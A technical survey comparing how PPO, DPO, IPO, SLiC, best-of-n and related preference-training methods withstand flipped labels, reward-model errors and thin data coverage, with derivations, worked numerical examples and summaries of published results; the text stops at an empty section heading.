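# Robustness of PPO, DPO, best-of-n and other preference methods under the same perturbations

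## The methods, the perturbations and what robustness means

Preference training uses comparative judgements to improve a language model's answers. People, or other models standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This stage normally follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as more complex than SFT because its data are noisier and it often relies on a learned stand-in for the true objective.

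Developers can use the judgements to get better answers in several ways. They can train a second model to score answers and then apply reinforcement learning against its scores, traditionally using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They can fit the language model to the judgements directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). They can also use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples several answers to each prompt and returns the one a scoring model rates highest. All of these methods start from judgements that contain mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree 60 to 75% of the time.

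Comparing how well different families of methods withstand mistakes in the preference judgements is hard to do in a single experiment, because the judgements enter each method at a different point. A perturbation that is large for one method may have no equivalent in another.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Most methods for learning from such pairs rest on a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y a hidden reward r(y) and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards. With the prompt omitted for brevity:

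P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula by assuming that annotators perceive each reward with a random error and choose whichever response then looks better. Some disagreement is therefore expected even among honest labels, 27% of which will favour the worse response when the gap is 1. A label flip adds a further error, because a person or a fault swaps the chosen and rejected responses after the annotator has formed a preference.

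The Bradley-Terry model can also fail without any flips. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three annotators each rank three answers consistently, but their pooled preferences form a cycle: two thirds prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. No assignment of rewards reproduces these preferences, so a method that assumes rewards will treat part of the pattern as noise.

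A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to give any response a score. It is often the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, its loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r))

The loss is small when the chosen response y_c scores well above the rejected response y_r. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. A flipped label swaps y_c and y_r, so the training step pushes their scores in the wrong direction.

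### PPO and its relatives

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes as π, to earn high scores. The objective has a brake in it:

maximise the average of r(y) over responses drawn from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's responses. It measures, in nats, how far the output distribution has moved. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

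PPO pursues this objective in rounds. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts β times the log ratio between the current policy and the reference. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward to expect from each point in a response onwards, and each token's advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. It also clips the ratio of new to old probability to a range around 1, which removes the incentive to move far in one step. PPO is an online method because it learns from responses the model has just produced.

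Papers from 2025 and 2026 often use simpler policy-gradient methods than PPO. REINFORCE drops both the critic and the clipping, and weights the gradient of each response by its reward. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic but keeps PPO's clipping. It also samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues remark in passing that GRPO needs no estimated reward model, but their own protocol takes one as input. On mathematics and programming tasks, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward, in which case preference labels are not used.

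### DPO, and the changes of loss that followed it

DPO removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used preference methods. Its loss follows from PPO's own objective in a few lines. Writing out the KL term turns that objective into the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

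Now define a new distribution by tilting the reference policy towards high reward:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition, the objective becomes −β × KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π_opt itself. If the reference gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.5, the optimum gives the better one about 88%.

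Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the need for it by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for one prompt, and in a difference the terms with Z cancel. Putting the expression into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the policy alone:

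−log σ( β log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − β log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) )

DPO trains the policy itself as a reward model, in which the implicit reward of a response y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is an offline method because the responses come from a fixed dataset.

A gradient step on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows the more the implicit rewards contradict the label. If the implicit reward of the truly better response is already 2 higher, a correct label has weight σ(−2), or 0.12, while a flipped label has weight 0.88, more than seven times as much. An ordinary reward model weights pairs the same way because its loss has the same form, but in DPO a step on a flipped label changes the probabilities of the answers that users will receive.

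Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the log ratios and changes the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the observation that a response which wins every recorded comparison needs an infinite reward advantage under Bradley-Terry, and an infinite advantage overwhelms any KL penalty. Their objective replaces the reward by the plain probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1. Let h stand for the log ratio gap log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)). The IPO loss on a pair is

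(h − 1/(2τ))²

with τ in the role that β has in DPO. The gap now has a finite target, and a larger τ brings the target closer to zero and the policy closer to the reference.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge. In the version by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, the loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y_c) + log π(y_r)) − λ log π(y_target)

The hinge term penalizes the policy until the margin between the two log probabilities reaches δ, and is zero after that. It doesn't include a reference policy. Instead, the last term restrains the policy by keeping up the probability of a target response, which is either human-written or the best-ranked of the model's own samples.

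Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as combinations of a loss function, a policy that normalises the log probabilities, and a policy that supplied the data. The choice of loss alone changes the effect of a bad label. When a pair's label is flipped and the policy strongly prefers the truly better response, DPO's gradient with respect to the log ratio gap approaches a maximum size of β, and SLiC's gradient with respect to the log probabilities has constant size. IPO's gradient grows without limit, in proportion to the distance from the target. When the policy already satisfies a label by a wide margin, DPO still widens the margin slightly, SLiC has no effect, and IPO narrows it. These formulas do not establish which property matters more on a real dataset.

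### Best-of-n and best-of-n cloning

Best-of-n changes no weights. For each prompt the system draws n responses from a model, usually the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. The number n does the work that β does elsewhere. Coste and colleagues compute the distance from the reference policy from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and about 8.4 for n = 12,500, the largest n in their experiments. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so strong optimisation soon becomes impractical.

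Best-of-n cloning is a training method in which the developer runs best-of-n on a set of training prompts and then fine-tunes the model to imitate the winners. The fine-tuned model then needs only one sample per prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried it in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter model and the best of eight samples. The share of summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 44.96% after SFT to 63.24% when a reward model picked the winners, and to 65.43% when a model that compared summaries two at a time picked them. The comparison model also judged the final summaries, which may have inflated the last figure. Coste and colleagues use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, while Lambert uses it for the training procedure.

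### Where each perturbation enters

| Perturbation | PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO | DPO, IPO, SLiC on fixed pairs | Best-of-n | Best-of-n cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | through the reward model | directly, in the policy's loss | through the reward model | through the reward model, then into the weights |
| Error added to the reward model | in every score used for training | no exact counterpart | in the choice among n answers | in the choice of answers to imitate |
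| New kinds of prompt after training | the policy must generalise | the policy must generalise | the sampling model and the reward model must both generalise | the policy must generalise |
| Changed settings | β, learning rate, clipping, group size | β, τ or δ, learning rate, number of passes over the data | n | n, learning rate |

Flipped labels affect PPO and best-of-n only through the reward model. This can help, because a reward model fits one function to all the pairs, and if it fits loosely, isolated bad labels barely change its scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make a related argument that, in practice, the reward model underfits one-sided labels, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference, and that DPO loses this safeguard. Using a reward model can also do harm, because one that has learned a wrong pattern will apply it to every new response PPO generates. How flips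 affect the optimum itself is a theoretical question.

Flipped labels can also affect DPO through its reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference, but when none is available, they first fit a reference model to the chosen responses. If labels are flipped, some of those responses are the worse ones, so the reference model that is meant to constrain training is itself trained to imitate them.

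The loss alone also doesn't determine how a labelling error reaches the policy, as the two versions of SLiC by Zhao and colleagues show. The direct version trains on the human pairs. The sample-and-rank version draws new responses from the SFT model and labels them with a model trained on the human pairs, so a human labelling error has to pass through that model first. In the 2023 experiments, the direct version won 82.92% of comparisons with human-written summaries and the best sample-and-rank version won 86.21%, as judged by the ranking model that had supplied the training labels. More tellingly, summaries from the direct version kept getting longer during training, whereas sample-and-rank converged. Many DPO pipelines now include a reward model too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a filter that drops pairs whose rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. Such a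 filter can remove flipped labels, but it also lets reward-model errors affect DPO.

Errors in the reward are harder to apply equally across methods. An experimenter can add a bonus for long answers to a reward model, and PPO will train on the altered scores while best-of-n selects by them. DPO has no separate score to alter. The nearest substitute is to relabel the preference pairs with the altered reward and run DPO on them, but this loses information. With hard labels, an error affects a pair only if it changes which response scores higher. Even an enormous bonus for an unusual kind of answer has no effect on the labels if the dataset contains no such answers, although PPO may well find one by sampling.

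PPO and best-of-n are sensitive to different reward errors. Doubling every score leaves best-of-n unchanged because the ranking stays the same, but in PPO it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty weight β. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so the doubling cancels out.

One perturbation reduces coverage, which is how much probability the data or the reference policy gives to the responses a good policy would produce. When coverage is poor, the preference pairs contain little or no evidence about those responses, so factors other than the labels determine how likely the trained policy is to produce them.

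Zeng and colleagues report a small example with three possible answers. The reference policy splits its probability between the first two, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The exact solution to the PPO objective puts all the probability on the first answer. The DPO loss can be just as low with most of the probability on the third, which appears in no comparison. This limits a well-known result. Rafailov and colleagues, and later Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues under weaker assumptions, proved that DPO and the KL-penalised reward objective share an optimum, but that optimum is unique only if the data cover the responses in question.

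### Three meanings of an identical perturbation

Because the entry points differ, an experimenter who wants to treat two methods alike must decide what to hold equal.

A same-data comparison gives every method the same corrupted preference pairs, as when a developer has one dataset and must choose a pipeline. Because this compares whole pipelines, PPO's result depends on the size and quality of a reward model that DPO does not have. If PPO does better, the reward model may be the reason.

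In a same-reward comparison, the methods optimise the same faulty score, so only the optimiser differs. Coste and colleagues ran PPO and best-of-n on the same reward models, which they had trained once on clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. DPO can be included only through relabelled pairs, with the losses described above.

A same-KL comparison measures each method's quality at the same distance from the reference policy. Without this control, a method could look robust only because it has barely moved. Using the same KL coefficient β for each method does not ensure equal distances. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed on toy problems that DPO can drive a probability to zero whatever the value of β, if the labels are one-sided. PPO and best-of-n are especially hard to compare at the same KL. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats. Most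 PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, but that range extends far beyond what best-of-n can reach, since 150 nats would take more than 10^65 samples per prompt. Coste and colleagues also warn that the two KL scales differ, partly because they calculate KL differently for each method.

A method can do better than another in one of these comparisons and worse in a different one without contradiction. The claim that PPO is more robust than DPO has a definite meaning only if we know which quantity the experimenter held fixed.

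### Four measures of robustness

To define robustness, let S(p) be a method's score after training or selection under a perturbation of size p, for example a fraction p of flipped labels. The score has to come from a gold reward, which is whatever the experimenter treats as the truth (human judgement or, in many experiments, a larger reward model). It can't come from the proxy reward, which the method optimises, because the proxy reward can rise while the gold reward falls. This is called overoptimisation.

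Four quantities then compete for the name:

- the level, S(p), which is the score under the perturbation;
- the drop, S(0) − S(p), which is the loss relative to the method's own clean result;
- the slope, the average change in S per unit of p over a range of sizes;
- the break-even size, the smallest p at which the method no longer beats the reference policy.

They can disagree about which method is better. In the invented example below, the score is the percentage of answers that judges prefer to the reference policy's, so the reference policy itself scores 50.

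| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with clean labels | 80 | 66 |
| Score with 20% flipped (level) | 68 | 62 |
| Score with 40% flipped | 44 | 54 |
| Drop at 20% | 12 | 4 |
| Slope, per 10 points of flips | −9 | −3 |
| Break-even size | about 35% | above 40% |

Method A is six points better by level when 20% of the labels are wrong, but method B is better by drop, slope and break-even size. A developer who knows that roughly a fifth of the labels are wrong should choose A. One who has no idea how many are wrong has a reason to prefer B, because at 40% B still improves on the reference, while A does worse than the reference.

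The drop is the most quoted of the four measures and the easiest to misread, because a method that learns nothing from its data has a drop of zero. Strong regularisation has a milder version of this effect, since a large β lowers both the clean score and the drop. Slope and break-even size are more informative about large perturbations, but they require several sizes of p, and experiments often have only two. Coste and colleagues, for example, tested labels that were either clean or 25% flipped, which is enough to calculate levels and a drop but not to tell whether the decline is steady or turns into a collapse at 30%.

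## What theory predicts when preference data are noisy or thin

Consider a prompt with two possible responses, a reference policy that gives each of them 50%, and β = 1. Annotators prefer the better response in 90% of comparisons, which under Bradley-Terry means a reward gap of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Now a fault flips 20% of the labels at random. The better response wins a recorded comparison if the annotator preferred it and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred the other one and the label flipped:

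0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

With unlimited data, a reward model fits the 74% preference rate in the flipped labels, so its reward gap falls to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the ideal PPO policy then chooses the better response 74% of the time instead of 90%. DPO has the same optimal policy. Best-of-2 returns the better response unless both samples are the worse one, so it chooses the better response 75% of the time. The flips don't change this figure, because the better response still has the higher score.

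| Chance of choosing the better response | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 1 | 90% | 74% | 58% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 90% | 74% | 58% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Best-of-2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove the general form of the DPO row. If P is the true preference rate and η < 1/2 is the flip rate, the best DPO model predicts P + (1 − 2P)η. This differs from P by 2η × |P − 1/2|, or 0.16 in this case. They correctly conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise, but the theorem is no reason to prefer PPO. The error arises because the logistic loss is minimized at the observed preference rate, and an ordinary reward model is trained with the same loss.

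With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any set of rewards, randomly flipped preference labels affect PPO and DPO equally. Any gap between them in an experiment must come from finite data, a limited model, or training that stops short of the optimum.

IPO's drop in the table is small mainly because τ = 1 keeps the policy close to the reference even with clean labels. Its fitted log ratio gap is (2P − 1)/(2τ), so flips multiply every gap by 1 − 2η, as a larger τ would. Under Bradley-Terry, flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% flips, no observed rate can exceed 80%, so a pair's log odds can't exceed 1.39 however large the true gap was, while very small gaps keep about 60% of their size. In the two-response case, a developer could offset the flips by lowering β to 0.48, but no single β restores all gaps at once.

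The uneven shrinkage can also change the ranking that best-of-n relies on. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4.8, 0 and 2.4, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With clean labels, the fitted rewards place A just above B. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap between A and C shrinks from 5 to 1.36, while the two gaps of 2.4 that separate B from C shrink to 1.10 each. B is then 2.20 above C and ranks higher than A. A reward model and DPO would both learn this wrong order, and best-of-n would select by it. The flips do not change the ranking when there are only two responses, or when annotators compare every pair equally often.

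### The price of flips in labels

Label noise also affects best-of-2 when labels are few. With five labels for the pair, the majority favours the worse response 0.9% of the time if the labels are clean and 11.4% of the time if each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. A reward model that follows the majority ranks the pair backwards in those cases, so the average success of best-of-2 falls from 74.6% with clean labels to 69.3% with noisy ones.

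Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work out how many extra labels a given flip rate costs a learner who knows that rate. Writing ε for the flip rate, they replace the DPO loss on each pair with

((1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label swapped) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. In the two-response case, it moves the optimum from 74% back to (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%. An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss with weight ε instead of subtracting it. This makes the policy more cautious but moves the optimum further from the truth, to 64%.

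For a policy whose log probabilities are linear in d parameters, trained on n pairs with good coverage of the relevant features, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected method falls short of the optimal policy's reward by at most a constant times

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

If a fraction ε of the preference labels is flipped, keeping the same guarantee therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%. The flip rate is rarely known, so they suggest tuning it by cross-validation. They also note that the same correction applies to reward-model training, so PPO can use it too.

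Plain DPO, IPO and SLiC, without a correction, are the subject of Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They ask how often, after a limited number of training steps, the implicit reward ranks a new pair the wrong way. In their model the prompts form two clusters of d-dimensional vectors on a sphere. One cluster prefers a certain response token and the other prefers its opposite. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and the flip rate over N training examples stays below

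1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N))

then with high probability the share of misranked pairs is at most

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c. The flip rate is absent from this second expression. Below the threshold, well-separated data keep the error close to zero even when many labels are wrong, because the correct labels in each cluster outvote the flipped ones.

The guarantee is very sensitive to γ. In 4,096 dimensions, the embedding size of the 8-billion-parameter model tested, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹⁰ for γ = 0.25 but 0.37 for γ = 0.05, at which point the bound guarantees almost nothing. The number of examples needed to tolerate a flip rate ε grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so a 40% flip rate again contributes a factor of 25, although the two analyses have little else in common. As the flip rate nears 50%, the error rises almost linearly towards one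 half.

Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with statements that express a given attitude. The distance between the model's average embeddings of the two classes was 18.3 for statements about willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Under all three losses, accuracy held at higher flip rates on the better-separated acausal-trade statements.

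The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC because they behave alike at the start of training. The policy still equals the reference then, so every log ratio gap is zero, and the three losses have gradients that differ only by a constant factor. They begin to react differently to a flipped label later, once the margins are large. The theorem does not extend to PPO. It also concerns only how a policy ranks two given responses, and a policy can rank such pairs correctly and still generate poor text.

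Flipped labels are also hard to identify by their high loss early in training. In an example from Liang and colleagues, 30% of labels are flipped and annotators favour the better response 60% of the time. In this case, DPO's loss is guaranteed to be higher on a flipped pair than on a clean one only if the model's predicted preference rates are already within 4 percentage points of their optimum.

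### When the policy cannot express the reward

The equality of PPO and DPO also assumed that the policy can represent any set of rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops this assumption but keeps the data perfect, with unlimited comparisons and no flipped labels. It compares DPO with two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a reward model and then uses PPO or a related method.

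Because DPO's implicit reward is a function of the policy, a limited policy can express only some rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO chooses, among the rewards it can express, the one whose predicted preference rates are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by the number of times it was compared. If the true reward is among them, the weights don't affect the result. Otherwise, DPO must sacrifice accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, and it favors the pairs with the most comparisons.

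The example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Almost all the comparisons in the dataset are between the first response and the third. DPO learns from them to score the first above the third, which this policy can do only by raising θ. This lowers the probability of the second response, although the data contain no evidence against it.

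Two-stage RLHF compares the three rewards directly. At θ = 0, raising θ moves probability from a reward of 3 to a reward of 2, so RLHF lowers θ. For β = 10 the results are:

| Training | θ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 2.000 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between first and third | 0.100 | 1.968 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | −0.043 | 2.014 |
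| Two-stage RLHF with the correct rewards | −0.053 | 2.018 |

When every pair of responses is compared equally often, DPO does almost as well as RLHF. It starts to move in the harmful direction when comparisons of the first and third responses outnumber those of any other pair by more than about 3.6 to 1. A developer who collects more comparisons of the first and third responses could therefore turn an improvement into a decline, even if every new label is correct.

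RLHF cannot lower the expected reward here, because keeping the reference policy incurs no KL penalty, so any policy that scores better on the RLHF objective must have at least as much expected reward. This guarantee covers only the reward that RLHF optimises. A reward model as limited as the policy would have to make the same compromise between pairs, and RLHF would then optimise the distorted reward. The advantage therefore depends on the reward model being more flexible, for the task in hand, than the policy's implicit reward. Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same SFT model, and a one-parameter example cannot show how large the difference is for a network with billions of parameters. However, Gopalan and colleagues report that a version of DPO with extra variables to absorb the misfit agreed better with held-out human preferences than plain DPO did.

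### Responses the data do not cover

In that example the reference policy gave every response an equal chance, so coverage was perfect. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study imperfect coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measure coverage by the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) that a policy π reaches on any response. Global coverage means this ratio is at most some constant C_global for every possible policy, which requires the reference policy to give every response a probability of at least 1/C_global. Local coverage limits the ratio to a constant C_local only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

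Let e be the root mean square error of the learned reward on responses drawn from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C_global × e, and two-stage RLHF by at most a constant times C_local × e. C_local is at most C_global and may be much smaller.

RLHF needs only local coverage because its KL penalty applies to responses sampled from the current policy. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. DPO constrains the policy only on responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy produces only two of them, and β = 1. If DPO learns implicit rewards for those two that are both 0.1 too low, its loss is unaffected because it depends only on the difference between them. But their probabilities add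 up to e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity.

This result is stronger than the earlier three-answer example from Zeng and colleagues, because here DPO has learned the rewards of the covered responses almost perfectly. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever output such a policy. The counterexample shows that a small loss doesn't rule it out. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model's scores had no upper limit, but they consider this unrealistic because PPO implementations commonly clip or normalise rewards.

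The constants are also hard to apply to real language models, which give every text a nonzero probability. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 10%, the response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so C_global is at least 10¹⁰⁰. RLHF's guarantee can become almost as weak, because C_local can grow exponentially with the KL limit, which is 100 nats when R = 5 and β = 0.1. The theorem identifies a mechanism by which thin data hurt DPO more than RLHF, but it gives little indication of the size of the effect.

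The bounds multiply reward error by a coverage term, so the effects of noise and thin data compound. In the two-response case, flipping 20% of the preference labels leaves a reward error of 0.58 after removing any constant common to both responses, and more data won't reduce it. With a uniform reference over two responses, the coverage constant is at most 2. The same reward error on a poorly covered prompt could degrade the policy far more.

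To test the mechanism, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses to the DPO loss. They call the result hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO. It needs no new labels and no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts in 2024, with three seeds per setting, it improved on DPO at both model sizes:

| Model size | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
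| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's policy stayed closer to the reference model and its answers improved, as the coverage argument predicts. But its win rate remained below published PPO results in a similar set-up, so DPO's lack of a KL penalty on fresh samples probably doesn't explain all of the difference between DPO and PPO.

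### Which component each method may have wrong

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by which components must be correct. In the paper, the reference policy is the policy assumed to have generated the responses in the dataset. It can easily be wrong when those responses came from other models.

| Method | Preference model | Separate reward model | Reference policy |
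|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | must be right (Bradley-Terry) | must be right | may be wrong |
| DPO | must be right (Bradley-Terry) | has none | must be right |
| IPO | may be wrong | has none | must be right |
| General preference model | must be right, but need not be Bradley-Terry | has none | may be wrong |
| Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) | may be wrong if the reference is right | has none | may be wrong if the preference model is right |

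Xu and colleagues say DPO is robust to a wrong reward model because it doesn't train one. This robustness is narrow, since the misspecification result above shows that DPO's policy serves as its reward model and can be a bad one.

DRPO, the paper's own method, predicts how often a policy's responses would beat the reference policy's, then corrects the prediction using the recorded labels. The correction weights each prediction error by π(y)/π_ref(y), so that the dataset approximates samples from π. If the preference model is right, the errors average to zero whatever the weights. If the reference policy is right, the weights are correct and the weighted errors cancel the preference model's bias.

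Label flips have no separate column, but they are relevant to the first one. With three or more responses, even uniform flips generally produce preference rates that no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can match, because they shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. PPO and DPO both need Bradley-Terry to be right, so the classification gives no reason to expect flips to favour either. Flips also affect DRPO, which estimates preferences as recorded. If 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference rate of 90% becomes 74%. As with IPO, uniform flips shrink all preferences towards one half in equal proportion, so the KL penalty gains relative weight.

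### Does DPO lose linearly and RLHF quadratically?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, does predict that corrupted preferences affect the two families differently. It defines misspecification γ as the largest difference between a true preference rate and the rate that Bradley-Terry gives for the best-fitting reward. (This γ is unrelated to the cluster concentration above.) Under its theorem, DPO's shortfall is at least of order γ, and RLHF's is at most of order γ². Ignoring constants, DPO's shortfall would be at least ten times RLHF's at γ = 0.1.

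The result assumes that the reward model class contains a model whose error is at most a constant times γ². Guo argues that a neural reward model satisfies this if its width is at least a constant times n/γ, where n is the number of items to rank. DPO instead fits the corrupted rate (1 − γ)P + γ/2, which shifts its rewards by an amount proportional to γ.

Random flips at a rate of γ/2 produce that same corrupted rate, so the two-response case can serve as a test, with γ = 0.4 for 20% flips. DPO and a reward model trained on the same labels with the same loss both fit 74%, however wide the reward model is. The assumption guarantees that the class contains a nearly correct reward model, but training selects the one that best matches the labels, and extra width only helps it match the corrupted rates more closely. With two responses, no method could recover the true rate from these labels alone,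 because a true rate of 90% with 20% flips gives the same observed rate as a true rate of 74% with no flips.

In this case, PPO and DPO have the same loss, which grows linearly with the flip rate when measured in expected reward and roughly quadratically when measured in the KL-penalised objective. The policy chooses the better response 82% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 74% with 20% flipped. Doubling the flip rate in this way doubles the expected reward lost, from 0.18 to 0.35. The loss in the KL-penalised objective equals β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the optimal one, and rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Its growth is roughly quadratic because the objective is flat near its optimum.

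Outside information, such as a set of clean labels or a known flip rate, could let a reward model correct for the corruption, but DPO could use both too. A reward model too small to fit isolated errors might also average them out, but the theorem requires a large one.

Guo also reports a simulation with 500 items and 50 trials per setting. With the widest reward model, RLHF's expected reward fell from 0.942 to 0.886 at γ = 0.1 and 0.841 at γ = 0.2, losses of 0.056 and 0.101. DPO lost 0.120 and 0.210. Both losses grew roughly linearly, whereas a quadratic loss would have quadrupled when γ doubled. RLHF lost about half as much as DPO with the widest reward model, but with the narrowest it lost 0.107 and 0.189, nearly as much as DPO. The reward model's capacity therefore accounted for most of RLHF's advantage in this simulation.

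## What theory predicts when the reward model is wrong

The same mistake in a reward model can have quite different effects in best-of-n and KL-regularised reinforcement learning, because best-of-n depends only on how the model ranks the responses, while KL-regularised reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses to a given prompt that score lower than a particular response. For a response sampled from the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest u of n samples, so it multiplies the probability of a response at u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the responses that best-of-n returns,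 which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

The derivation treats u as continuous, which is accurate only if no single response has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. In its counterexample, two responses are equally likely, so the true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats.

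| n | Formula | True KL with two equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition. One-word answers do not, so a same-KL comparison that relies on the formula overstates how far best-of-n has moved on them.

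The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n does not include the quality of the reward model. A reward model that ranks responses at random moves the policy as far as a perfect one does, so the KL divergence does not show whether the scores are wrong.

### When best-of-n and reinforcement learning coincide

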